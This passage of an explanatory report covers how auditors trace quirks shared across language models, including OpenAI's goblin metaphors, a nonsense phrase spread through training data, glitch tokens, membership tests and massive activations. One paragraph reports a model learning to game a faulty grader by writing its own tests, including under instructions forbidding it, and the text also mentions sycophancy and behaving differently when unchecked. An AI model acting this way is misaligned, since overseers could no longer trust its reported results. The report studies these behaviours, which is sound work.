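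It isn't clear how these rates would change in larger models. The failures between larger models come from few attempts. If the six OLMo–Qwen attempts had been independent and each had Pythia's 19% chance of success, all six would have failed about 28% of the time. But some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability, which a commercial developer would avoid. If larger models rely more on the order of the numbers, transfer between unrelated ones may be rarer, and a positive result would then be stronger evidence of shared descent. Testing this would require pretraining large models several times.

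### Calibrating an audit with model suites

Suites like PolyPythia and DataDecide separate factors that usually occur together in public models, so they provide a null baseline for each factor. The ten auditors could run their procedure on such a suite before comparing the assistants. They might find that the direction matches equally well between models trained on the same text whether or not they share starting weights, in which case a match between two assistants would not be evidence of a common base.

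Auditors would first have to check that the models in the suite differ as labelled. PolyPythia includes three models that are supposed to differ from Pythia-160M only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that the earliest saved copies did differ, but that one step later the weights were identical to Pythia-160M's. To confirm that the finished models came from these weights, they checked the rows of numbers reserved for tokens that never occur in the text. Training shrinks these rows without changing their direction, and in all three models they still pointed the same way as in the copy saved after one step, with cosines above 0.999999997. Anyone who trusted the labels would have thought the models were similar despite independent starting weights, when the similarity came from shared ones. Tang and colleagues' own retraining also had a hidden difference, because a newer version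 of the training software lowered the learning rate on a different schedule. The resulting model behaved unlike the others.

The 26,879 runs between Pythia models with different starting weights and data orders involve only four base models, so a peculiarity of one of them affects thousands of runs. The models in the suites have had no post-training, so they don't differ in teacher or reward. Auditors who suspect that a shared teacher or reward caused an anomaly would have to vary it themselves.

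## How OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit

A training reward can unintentionally give a whole series of models the same quirk. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company searched its own records for the cause of one such quirk. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) quotes ChatGPT blaming a "file-format goblin" for trouble converting a presentation.

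OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to include the word in a check of verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that the new model was responsible, but not which part of it, and OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming. It investigated again after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

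### Comparing settings and rewards

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added hidden instructions to their conversations. The one called Nerdy told the model to be a playful mentor and to avoid taking itself too seriously. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

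(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI concluded that the habit was not simply a broad internet trend, because a trend should have spread more evenly across the settings. This is a good argument against a trend as the whole explanation, but a trend could still have played a smaller role, since the models may have learned the metaphor from web text and used it mainly when told to be playful. The split also left other explanations open. The Nerdy instructions might have produced the goblins without any special training, and newer models might have followed those instructions more closely. People who chose Nerdy might also have talked about fantasy games more than other users.

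The investigators next looked at the rewards used in reinforcement learning. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned these creatures.

The answers in each comparison responded to the same task, so a difference in subject can't explain the scores. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the datasets were independent and each was equally likely to favour either side, 16 or more of the 21 would favour the creatures only about 1.3% of the time.

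The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or a playful style that often included it. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. Either kind of reward would make goblins more common, but the difference matters for the repair, because a model rewarded for whimsical metaphors in general could start using raccoons instead of goblins.

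Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally, and the goblins seem to predate GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's blog post *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports "gremlin" in a GPT-4o chat from November 2024 and "goblin" in a chat from March 2025. OpenAI also acknowledges that the pattern may have started earlier. The Nerdy reward may therefore have amplified a habit that came from elsewhere.

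OpenAI had seen a more extreme version of this before. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a team there once trained a GPT model too hard to maximize a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, so the model learned to steer every text towards one, whatever the prompt.

### How the habit spread beyond one setting

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other responses. To see whether the habit was spreading, the investigators tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

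Mentions of goblins became more common both with and without the instructions, so the instructions can't be the only cause. This parallel rise fits OpenAI's explanation that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. However, both curves come from the same training process, so something else in it, such as a second reward or a batch of playful examples, could have raised them together. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would be a decisive test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

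In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that a reward given under one set of instructions can affect behaviour under others. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model could earn full marks by writing its own test function, as long as the function ran without error. It never cheated this way before training. Afterwards, it cheated on 49.8% of problems under the training instructions and on 53.6% under instructions that forbade cheating.

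The researchers also taught models to mention goblins by training them on example answers instead of rewards. How far the habit spread depended on the instructions used in training. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under those instructions and in 50.5% under others. When they trained a model as a "Playful Mentor", a role much like Nerdy, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher in that role than elsewhere. Across 120 trained models, habits tended to stay more confined to the training instructions the further those instructions moved the model's activations from their usual state (average correlation 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

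This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a habit can be highly concentrated in one setting and still spread to every other. The two findings use different scales. Suppose goblins appear in 1% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of the rest, and these rates then rise to 4% and 0.04%. Both rates have quadrupled, as in OpenAI's parallel rise, while the gap between them has grown from about 1 to 4 percentage points.

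Earlier training also affects how far a habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to be sycophantic, by confirming users' wrong answers, under particular instructions. On average, it was 20.7 points more sycophantic under those instructions than under others. The gap was only 7.4 points if the model had previously learned to mention goblins without any special instructions. A commercial model goes through many rounds of training, so its developer can't safely assume that a trait rewarded in one personality will stay there.

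As one remedy, Zhao and colleagues penalised changes in how the model behaves when it has no special instructions. In Qwen3-4B, the goblin rate under other instructions fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training instructions rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. A developer could use such a penalty to keep a personality distinctive without changing the rest of the product.

### From one model's answers to the next model's training data

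OpenAI identified a second way for the habit to spread. Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. If a reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next model learns to mention goblins more often too. This resembles distillation between companies, except that the teacher and student models have the same developer.

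When the investigators searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 could therefore have learned the habit from this data. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples there were, which models wrote them or how GPT-5.5 would have behaved without them. It also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 started from an earlier model's weights, which could have carried the habit too.

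OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. If responses that would previously have used Nerdy had mentioned goblins only as often as other responses did, total mentions of "goblin" would have fallen by about two-thirds. The drop is also evidence against the idea that Nerdy users brought up goblins themselves, because they could have kept doing so under another setting.

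But retiring the Nerdy personality removed some instructions from ChatGPT and left the model's weights unchanged, so it did not test whether the reward caused the habit. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did with Nerdy turned off. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it had not yet removed the reward or filtered the creature words out of the training data.

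As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, which Willison (2026) quotes as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. Such an instruction can suppress a habit but does not remove it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the instruction. In May, the TidBITS writer still saw ChatGPT mention goblins.

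Training a model without the reward would test whether the reward caused the goblin habit, but OpenAI published its account too early to include such a model. Even if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, the reason would be uncertain, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together. Separating the two effects would take four training runs: one with only the reward removed, one with only the data filtered, one with both changes and one with neither.

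### What an outside auditor could have found

Outsiders could easily detect the habit. Arena, a website where people compare models, plotted how often successive GPT models used creature words and found an increase in GPT-5.5. Arena didn't use OpenAI's instruction against mentioning creatures, according to its post quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. The increase was clearest when the model was not in its high-thinking mode, according to techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026).

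Auditors can also build a timeline if old models remain available. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) did this for Claude's habit of naming fictional characters Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Across dated versions of Claude, the share of responses containing both names fell from 23% to 3% and then to zero, with small exceptions. An auditor could have asked each GPT model the same set of questions and compared the answers without worrying that users' topics had changed. While Nerdy was available, the auditor could also have put those questions to each personality and found that the goblin habit was concentrated in Nerdy.

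A poorly chosen test would have missed the goblin habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports about an hour of questioning GPT models at a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 named a giraffe all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G, and mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The piece took this as evidence that training from human feedback was not the cause, and a link to OpenAI's account was later added when that account appeared. Ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The questions also invited literal creatures, whereas the habit was to use creatures as metaphors.

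Finding the cause was much harder. In March 2026, users replying to pants2 in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* suggested engineering slang in the training data, reinforcement during tuning and a deliberate watermark as possible causes. Ace Linguist considered data from Tumblr and Reddit, but couldn't test the idea without knowing more precisely when that data was used. The blogger Scott Alexander came close by guessing that a few human raters liked goblins and that training had exaggerated their taste. Any of these causes would lead to more goblins in public outputs, so counting goblins could not show which explanation was right.

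| Question | Answerable from public outputs? | Most useful internal record |
|---|---|---|
| Did goblins become more common? | Yes, while older models remain available | Counts from all traffic |
| Were they concentrated in one personality? | Yes, by asking each personality the same questions | Traffic by setting |
| Did a reward favour them? | No | Training answers with their scores |
| Did the habit spread during training? | No | Dated samples or checkpoints |
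| Did later training data contain it? | No | The data, with the author of each example |
| Did the reward cause the habit? | No | Runs with and without the reward |

OpenAI could trace the habit to a particular reward only because it had the scored training answers. With access to GPT-5.5's weights alone, an auditor might have found a direction associated with creature metaphors, but not the reward that had strengthened the habit months earlier in another model.

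Outsiders can answer some of these questions when developers publish more of their work. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with and without training on human feedback and found words that the feedback-trained models used much more. In a separate experiment, people preferred texts containing many of those words, which supports the idea that human feedback is a cause of the overuse.

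Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and found at least one of 11 words, such as "Elias" or "lighthouse", in 88.3% of them. The training data for the institute's OLMo 3 is public, so they could examine it directly. At least one of the words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning. The figure was 8.0% in the data for preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

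These records show where the words were most common, but not how 3,053 of 78,958 stories came to dominate what the model writes. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steered the model away from adult content and copyrighted characters, leaving lighthouse stories as a safe choice, but they did not retrain the model to check. The other three developers keep the corresponding data for their models secret.

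### Rewards shared between companies

The models with the goblin habit all came from OpenAI, so the case shows spread within one company's line of models, not between companies. Three GPT models with the habit are also far from independent observations, because each may have learned from its predecessors' answers.

A reward could still affect several companies' models if the companies used the same reward model, a model trained to score answers in place of human judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges, and found that both preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. It then looked for the source of these biases in the training data of widely used reward models. Developers who use the same reward model may give their models the same biases without sharing weights, documents or a teacher model.

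The ten auditors could therefore ask each company which reward models it used and whether it had kept scored answers from training. For each task, they could sort the answers by how active the suspicious direction was as the model wrote them, then compare the scores. If a shared reward model consistently gave higher scores to answers where the direction was more active, it would be a specific candidate for the shared cause. The auditors could then test it as they would a suspected teacher, by training small models with that reward model replaced by another.

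## Tracing an anomaly to shared training data

OpenAI could search its own training records for goblins. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri had no such records when they looked for the source of "vegetative electron microscopy" (*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, 2025). The phrase is meaningless (the real technique is scanning electron microscopy), but models from both OpenAI and Anthropic reproduce it.

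According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper in 2022. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found it in several others, most with authors from Iran. He suggested that a computer had misread a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" stood directly opposite "electron microscopy". An AI model might then have learned the joined phrase and written it into later papers. Readers of the story proposed another origin, noting that the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

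Snoswell and colleagues concluded that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably came from both a scanning error and a translation error. Scans of two articles from the 1950s had run the columns together, and Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase, apparently because of a mistranslation. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it can't have put the phrase into those two papers. Language models may have contributed to its later spread. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

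### Which models completed the phrase

To find out which models would produce the phrase, the researchers asked them to continue snippets of the original articles. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers then compared what was known about the models' training data and named Common Crawl, a public web archive, as the most likely source.

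They could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024) lists GPT-3's other sources as web pages linked from Reddit, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. GPT-2 had also learned from pages linked from Reddit, and BERT from books and Wikipedia. Common Crawl was therefore the main new source, which makes it a plausible origin of the anomaly.

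But GPT-3 also has more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare text, so GPT-2 might have failed to produce the phrase even if its training text had contained it. BERT is a poor comparison because its developers built it to fill in missing words, not to continue a text. The prompts may also have helped GPT-3, since the original articles discuss vegetative cells and microscopes, and a capable model might combine the two. Prompts from unrelated articles would test this. Investigators would need small and large models trained on the same text, with and without Common Crawl, to separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

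The case for Common Crawl is weaker for the later models. GPT-4o could have picked up the phrase from an earlier OpenAI model's answers, and Claude from any website that repeated it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes filtered versions of Common Crawl as a foundation for training most language models. Showing that two developers used it would therefore add little, since many models without a given anomaly will have learned from it too. The cause would have to be particular pages that some developers kept and others filtered out.

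### Why an arbitrary error is better evidence than a common belief

Despite these gaps, the phrase is good evidence that the models share some source. Suppose a source containing a rare error passes it to each model with a probability of 0.5, so that two models both pick it up 25% of the time. Suppose also that a model without that source makes the error one time in a thousand. Two such models would both make it one time in a million. Finding the error in both models is then 250,000 times as likely if they share the source:

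0.5² / 0.001² = 250,000

A common belief is much less informative. If 90% of models trained on the source show it, and 60% of models not trained on the source also show it, the ratio is 0.9² / 0.6², or 2.25. The shared errors that Spiro and Fukui attributed to web text are closer to this case, because a person could easily make many of them too.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is only a guess, and people easily underestimate how often a strange error can recur. The phrase seems to have arisen twice, once from a scanner and once from a translation. A model translating from Farsi could produce it a third time without having read it. Several unrelated shared errors would therefore be much stronger evidence of shared training data than one.

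A shared arbitrary error is mainly evidence against convergent learning, since no task rewards a model for making it. The models could have got it from the same documents, a common base model or a common teacher, and the error alone doesn't show which. The ten assistants' direction is harder to trace to shared training data, because the idea that nobody will check an answer is common in human writing, and models could easily learn it from entirely different texts.

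### Glitch tokens

Some odd behaviour comes from data that only the tokenizer learned from. If a string is common enough in the tokenizer's sample to get its own token, but rare or absent in the model's training text, training hardly adjusts the numbers that represent the token, and the model may behave strangely when the token appears. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), named after the token "SolidGoldMagikarp", presents a way to detect these under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens, and notes that researchers have found them in many different models.

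Willison describes an under-trained token in GPT-4, " davidjl". When asked to repeat it, the model answered with strings such as "jndl" or "JDL". The token may come from the name of a Reddit user who posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. A large software project can also produce such a token by repeating a variable name thousands of times. In the code model StarCoder2, 44% of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them. *From Where Words Come* (2026) argues that developers could prevent such tokens by making tokenizers less dependent on large repositories.

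If two models malfunction on the same glitch token, the fault likely traces back to a shared tokenizer. An investigator might not find the string in the models' training text, because its absence from that text causes the fault. The search should cover the sample used to build the tokenizer, which may be a different collection.

A shared tokenizer doesn't produce identical faults, however. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found 1,827 glitch tokens common to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, a similarity of 65%. Two Llama 2 chat models of different sizes had 1,070 in common, a similarity of 34%, though they too share a tokenizer. So if one model handles a token correctly and another doesn't, that is weak evidence that their tokenizers differ.

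If a model understands a very rare token, its training text probably contained that string. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* relies on this inference. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-OSS, whose tokenizer extends the one in GPT-4o. The article used those weights to pick unusual tokens and asked GPT-5 about them. GPT-5 roughly understood a Chinese phrase from adult websites that the tokenizer stores as a single token. A model receives such a token as one number and can't see its characters, so GPT-5 could hardly have worked out the meaning from the spelling. This suggests that GPT-5 saw the phrase during training, but it doesn't show on which site. Tokens with more GitHub search results were understood more often (correlation 0.45), which could mean that the text came from GitHub or that those phrases are more common everywhere.

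### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Few anomalies have such a marker. The general method is membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. In the simplest version, the investigator computes the model's loss on the text and treats a low loss as a sign that the model has seen it. However, some texts are easy for any model to predict, which is also a problem in the search for a teacher model.

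Early membership tests looked better than they were because the texts researchers compared differed in more than whether a model had seen them. In one benchmark, the seen texts dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from after 2023, so a detector could succeed by recognising newer subjects. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, recounts how several groups exposed the problem in 2024. Duan and colleagues found that most tests on large language models barely beat guessing. Das and colleagues matched published results with classifiers that never used the model. Meeus and colleagues traced much of the apparent success to how researchers had assembled the texts, and Zhang, Das and colleagues argued that a membership test cannot prove that a model trained on a particular document.

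Membership tests remain unreliable even with better controls. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts inside and outside the training data for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. A classifier using only the words then scored an AUC of 0.50, which is chance. The best of 18 membership tests averaged 0.68 across the OLMo 2 models. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts, some tests' scores changed by as much as 0.42, so a poorly chosen comparison set could badly mislead an investigator.

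### Counting the copies

Nik Khah asked how many times a sentence must occur in a model's training data before the repetition has any detectable effect on the model's loss. The pretraining text of OLMo 2 and Pythia is public, and an index called infini-gram counts exactly how often a sentence occurs in each collection. Nik Khah took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*, and added 12 famous lines, such as the openings of well-known books. Most of the unseen comparison sentences were copies with one word replaced by a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house". Nik Khah checked that none of the comparison sentences occurred in OLMo's text.

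The table gives the results for an OLMo 2 model with a billion weights.

| Seen sentences | Copies in the training text | Unseen sentences | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 to 9 | Mostly one-word edits | 0.66 |
| Ordinary | 10 to 99 | Mostly one-word edits | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | 100 to 999 | Mostly one-word edits | 0.57 |
| Famous | Median 1,192 | One-word edits | 0.83 |
| Famous | Median 1,192 | Newly written modern prose | 0.94 |

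The ordinary sentences together scored 0.60. If the test measured memory, the score should rise with the number of copies, but it fell slightly from 1 to 999 copies. The 12 famous lines scored higher, at 0.83, though with so few lines the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.98. Replacing the edited lines with newly written prose raised the score to 0.94, even though the model and the famous lines stayed the same.

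Even the 0.60 probably doesn't come from memory. The model gave the original sentence a higher probability than its edited copy in more than 90% of the pairs, and gave the original's tokens about 1.5 times the probability on average. For ordinary sentences, this advantage was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times. Nik Khah concludes that the author's word fits the sentence better than the replacement does. An investigator who checked only which sentence in each pair was more probable would identify the original more than 90% of the time, and could mistake the better fit of the author's wording for proof that the model had trained on the sentence.

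### The same sentence in two model families

To remove differences between sentences, Nik Khah gave the same sentence to an OLMo model and a Pythia model of similar size. If L is a model's loss and n the number of copies in its training text, the two quantities to compare are

L(OLMo) − L(Pythia) and ln(n(OLMo) + 1) − ln(n(Pythia) + 1)

Suppose one sentence occurs 100 times in OLMo's training text and 10 times in Pythia's, and another from the same book occurs 20 times in each. The difference in logarithms is 2.2 for the first and 0 for the second. If exposure matters, OLMo should have a larger advantage over Pythia on the first sentence. The effect of each sentence's fluency or difficulty should mostly cancel out, because both models read the same words.

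Across 747 ordinary sentences, each compared only with others from the same book, the rank correlation between exposure and the loss difference was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion weights (p = 0.016) and −0.07 for models with about 13 billion (p = 0.067). Both correlations have the expected sign, but exposure explains less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference.

Comparing whole books gives a result that looks much stronger (a correlation of −0.94 between the six books' median values for the smaller pair of models), but it rests on only six points. One family may also predict Melville's prose more easily for reasons unrelated to the number of copies, such as how much other nineteenth-century writing it was trained on. If memorisation caused the pattern, it should be stronger in larger models, which memorise more, but Nik Khah found no sign of that.

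Exposure shows clearly only in text with a thousand copies or more. Such text tends to be famous and therefore common in both collections, so its low loss could come from the copies or from whatever else makes it famous. Where the collections differ enough to separate these explanations, the trace is almost too faint to measure. The problem is worse for someone looking for a shared cause, because text that nearly every developer used can't explain why some models have an anomaly and others lack it.

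The results cover English literary prose and models of up to 13 billion weights, and larger models may memorize more. In the largest OLMo model tested, the advantage of originals over edited copies did grow with the number of copies when Nik Khah included the famous lines (correlation 0.21, p = 0.039). Good style can't explain why a model chooses "vegetative" in the nonsense phrase, because a model that merely writes fluent English should prefer "scanning".

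### A dozen documents are easier than one

Nik Khah suggested that inserting known text during training would avoid this problem. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this on a realistic scale by rerunning the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with known documents inserted. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The developer's published run served as a comparison, since it had processed the same text in the same order except where the inserted documents replaced the original text.

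For documents inserted once, comparing the new model's loss with the twin's gave an AUC of 0.77. But with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, the test flagged only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If one candidate document in 20 was in the training data, only about 17% of the flags would be correct.

Pooling documents makes detection much easier. With 13 matched pairs, investigators have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that a model trained on the collection. That figure requires comparing the model with an exact twin, which nobody outside the experiment has. Comparing it with a model trained on the same text in a different order requires 14 pairs, and using the public checkpoint from before the final stage requires 87. Tests without a comparison model performed close to chance.

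Repetition also makes detection easier. Among scientific papers inserted several times, the test caught most at a 1% false-positive rate once the model had seen them between four and eight times. Nik Khah's results stayed flat up to a thousand copies, but Banaei and colleagues worked under conditions that favoured detection. They tested whole documents, often thousands of tokens long, inserted them near the end of training, and compared the model with an almost identical one. Nik Khah tested single sentences and had no such model for comparison.

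In their experiment, scientific papers that the researchers never inserted were also easier for the new model than for the twin, because the new model had trained on similar papers. This general gain was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from inserting a particular paper. Without the matched unseen papers for comparison, investigators would have wrongly concluded that the model had trained on papers that were never inserted.

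Further training does not necessarily erase the evidence. After the full official post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained. An assistant built from a base model could therefore still show signs of the base model's training data, though investigators would need the assistant's token probabilities to detect them. The experiment covers one small model, and a larger one may retain more of the effect.

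### Completing text that was never in the data

Investigators with only black-box access often ask the model to complete a text, as Snoswell and colleagues did. If it reproduces a long passage word for word, that may not mean the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining models in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first. They then deleted those passages from the training text and trained new models from scratch.

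The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Many had near-duplicates that the filter had missed, perhaps with a different character in the middle. Others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted text that matched only part of a passage, the share fell to about 1%. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a model to reproduce a chosen text using only fragments and altered copies, with no long stretch of the original in the data.

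Near-duplicates make it hard to say, in copyright disputes, what counts as having trained on a text. Someone tracing a shared anomaly can accept a near-duplicate as the source, since it can pass on the same error. But if investigators removed only the exact phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" and retrained, scans with slightly different spacing or spelling could stay in the data. If the new model still produced the phrase, they might wrongly rule out the training data as its cause.

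### What would settle the question

With a searchable corpus, investigators could replace much of this inference with a direct count. Infini-gram answers a query in about 30 milliseconds, but a count of zero doesn't prove that the text is absent. A faulty connection can also return zero, so Nik Khah began every batch with a sentence known to be in the corpus. The index finds only exact matches, so it misses a copy with even one different quotation mark.

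To link an anomaly to a page in Common Crawl, investigators also need to search the filtered text that the model learned from, because developers discard most of what Common Crawl contains. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages from Nepenthes, a tool that feeds web crawlers an endless maze of generated nonsense. Two of Common Crawl's 2025 crawls had captured 36 of these pages. FineWeb, a filtered dataset, includes more than 443 million documents from those two crawls, and a search of these documents found only one of the 36 pages. FineWeb's filter had rated the page's gibberish as English with a confidence of 0.985.

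Snoswell and colleagues did not report a search of this kind for the microscopy phrase. Investigators could count the phrase in the published training text of several open models, then check whether models trained on more copies complete it more often. If models trained on no copies still complete it, that would suggest near-duplicates or another source. Even a clear correlation would not establish that the copies caused the completions, because documents containing the phrase may come with other text from the same websites.

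Most companies disclose too little for such a search. OpenAI describes the data for GPT-OSS as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. That is less than it disclosed about GPT-3, and it would not have been enough to identify Common Crawl as a possible source. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most text, but not individual pages. Two summaries could show that both developers took text from the same journal's website, but not whether either model was trained on a particular badly scanned article. An auditor with confidential access could ask each developer to run the search and report only the counts.

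Retraining is the most direct test, and the experiment by Banaei and colleagues suggests a cheaper way to do it than repeating a company's full pretraining. Investigators could take two copies of an open model's late checkpoint, then add the suspected documents to one copy's remaining training text and similar documents without the error to the other's. If only the first copy acquired the anomaly, they would know that the documents can cause it. They would still need evidence that the companies had used those documents.

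The auditors of the ten assistants could try this with texts in which someone behaves differently because nobody will check the result, such as stories about cheating in unsupervised exams. They would train several copies with these texts and several with similar stories about supervised exams, then measure the direction in each. If it appeared equally strongly in both groups, those texts would probably not be the cause. The direction might then come from many scattered passages that no search would single out, or from something other than the data.

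## Massive activations and the role of architecture and optimizer

Models that share no documents, teachers or weights can still develop the same internal anomaly if their developers build and train them in the same way. The best-studied example is a pair of anomalies found together in GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and many other models. The first is massive activations, a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. The second is the attention sink, a pattern in which many attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another) put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is.

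An activation is massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median for its layer, according to a definition cited in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026). Massive activations appear in the same few channels (numbered positions in the list of activations) for almost any input. They usually occur at the first token and sometimes at a full stop or line break.

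### Why attention weights must sum to one

An attention head gives each visible token a score, turns the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted average of information from those tokens. The usual conversion is softmax:

weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

An attention head's softmax weights always sum to one, so it can't give every token a low weight. Suppose a head sees four tokens, none relevant to its task. If all four score 0, each gets 25% of the weight, and the head adds irrelevant information to the model's computation. If the first token scores 5 and the others 0, the first gets 98%. As long as that token contributes almost nothing, the head is effectively switched off. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise puts its weight on the first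 token.

The sink is usually the first token because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so the first is the only token that all the others can attend to. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention in an ordinary GPT-2 Medium. When they let the first ten tokens attend to one another, the sink moved to the fifth.

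Kaul and colleagues then added 1 to the denominator of softmax, which they call softmax-1. If all four scores are −5, the weights now add up to less than 3%, so the head can contribute almost nothing without needing a sink. They trained two small GPT-2 models that differed only in this respect. The first token got the largest weight in 53% of cases with ordinary softmax and in 2% with softmax-1. The sink in these models therefore depended on the requirement that weights sum to one, but many of the large activations remained with softmax-1.

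### Adam as a suspect

The layers of a language model pass information through the residual stream, a list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) pointed out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the architecture gives no obvious reason for single channels to stand out. Rotating the whole activation space and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would spread a large value in one channel over many without changing the model's outputs, so something during training must favour individual channels.

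The usual measure of how much a few channels stand out is kurtosis:

average of (x − mean)⁴ / (average of (x − mean)²)²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 999 of 1,000 activations are 1 or -1, in roughly equal numbers, and the last is 100, the kurtosis is above 800.

Elhage and colleagues tested possible causes on a model with 200 million weights. They first replaced LayerNorm, which has a separate multiplier for each channel, with a version that treats all channels alike, and the large values remained. To test whether rounding errors were the cause, they then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The models learned just as well, and kurtosis in the residual stream fell to about 3, but the large values were still there in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations. If the large values had been necessary to limit rounding errors,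 the rotation should have made performance worse, so rounding was an unlikely cause.

That left the Adam optimizer. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient (which shows how changing the weight would affect the loss) and another, v, of its square. It then changes the weight by

−η × m / √v

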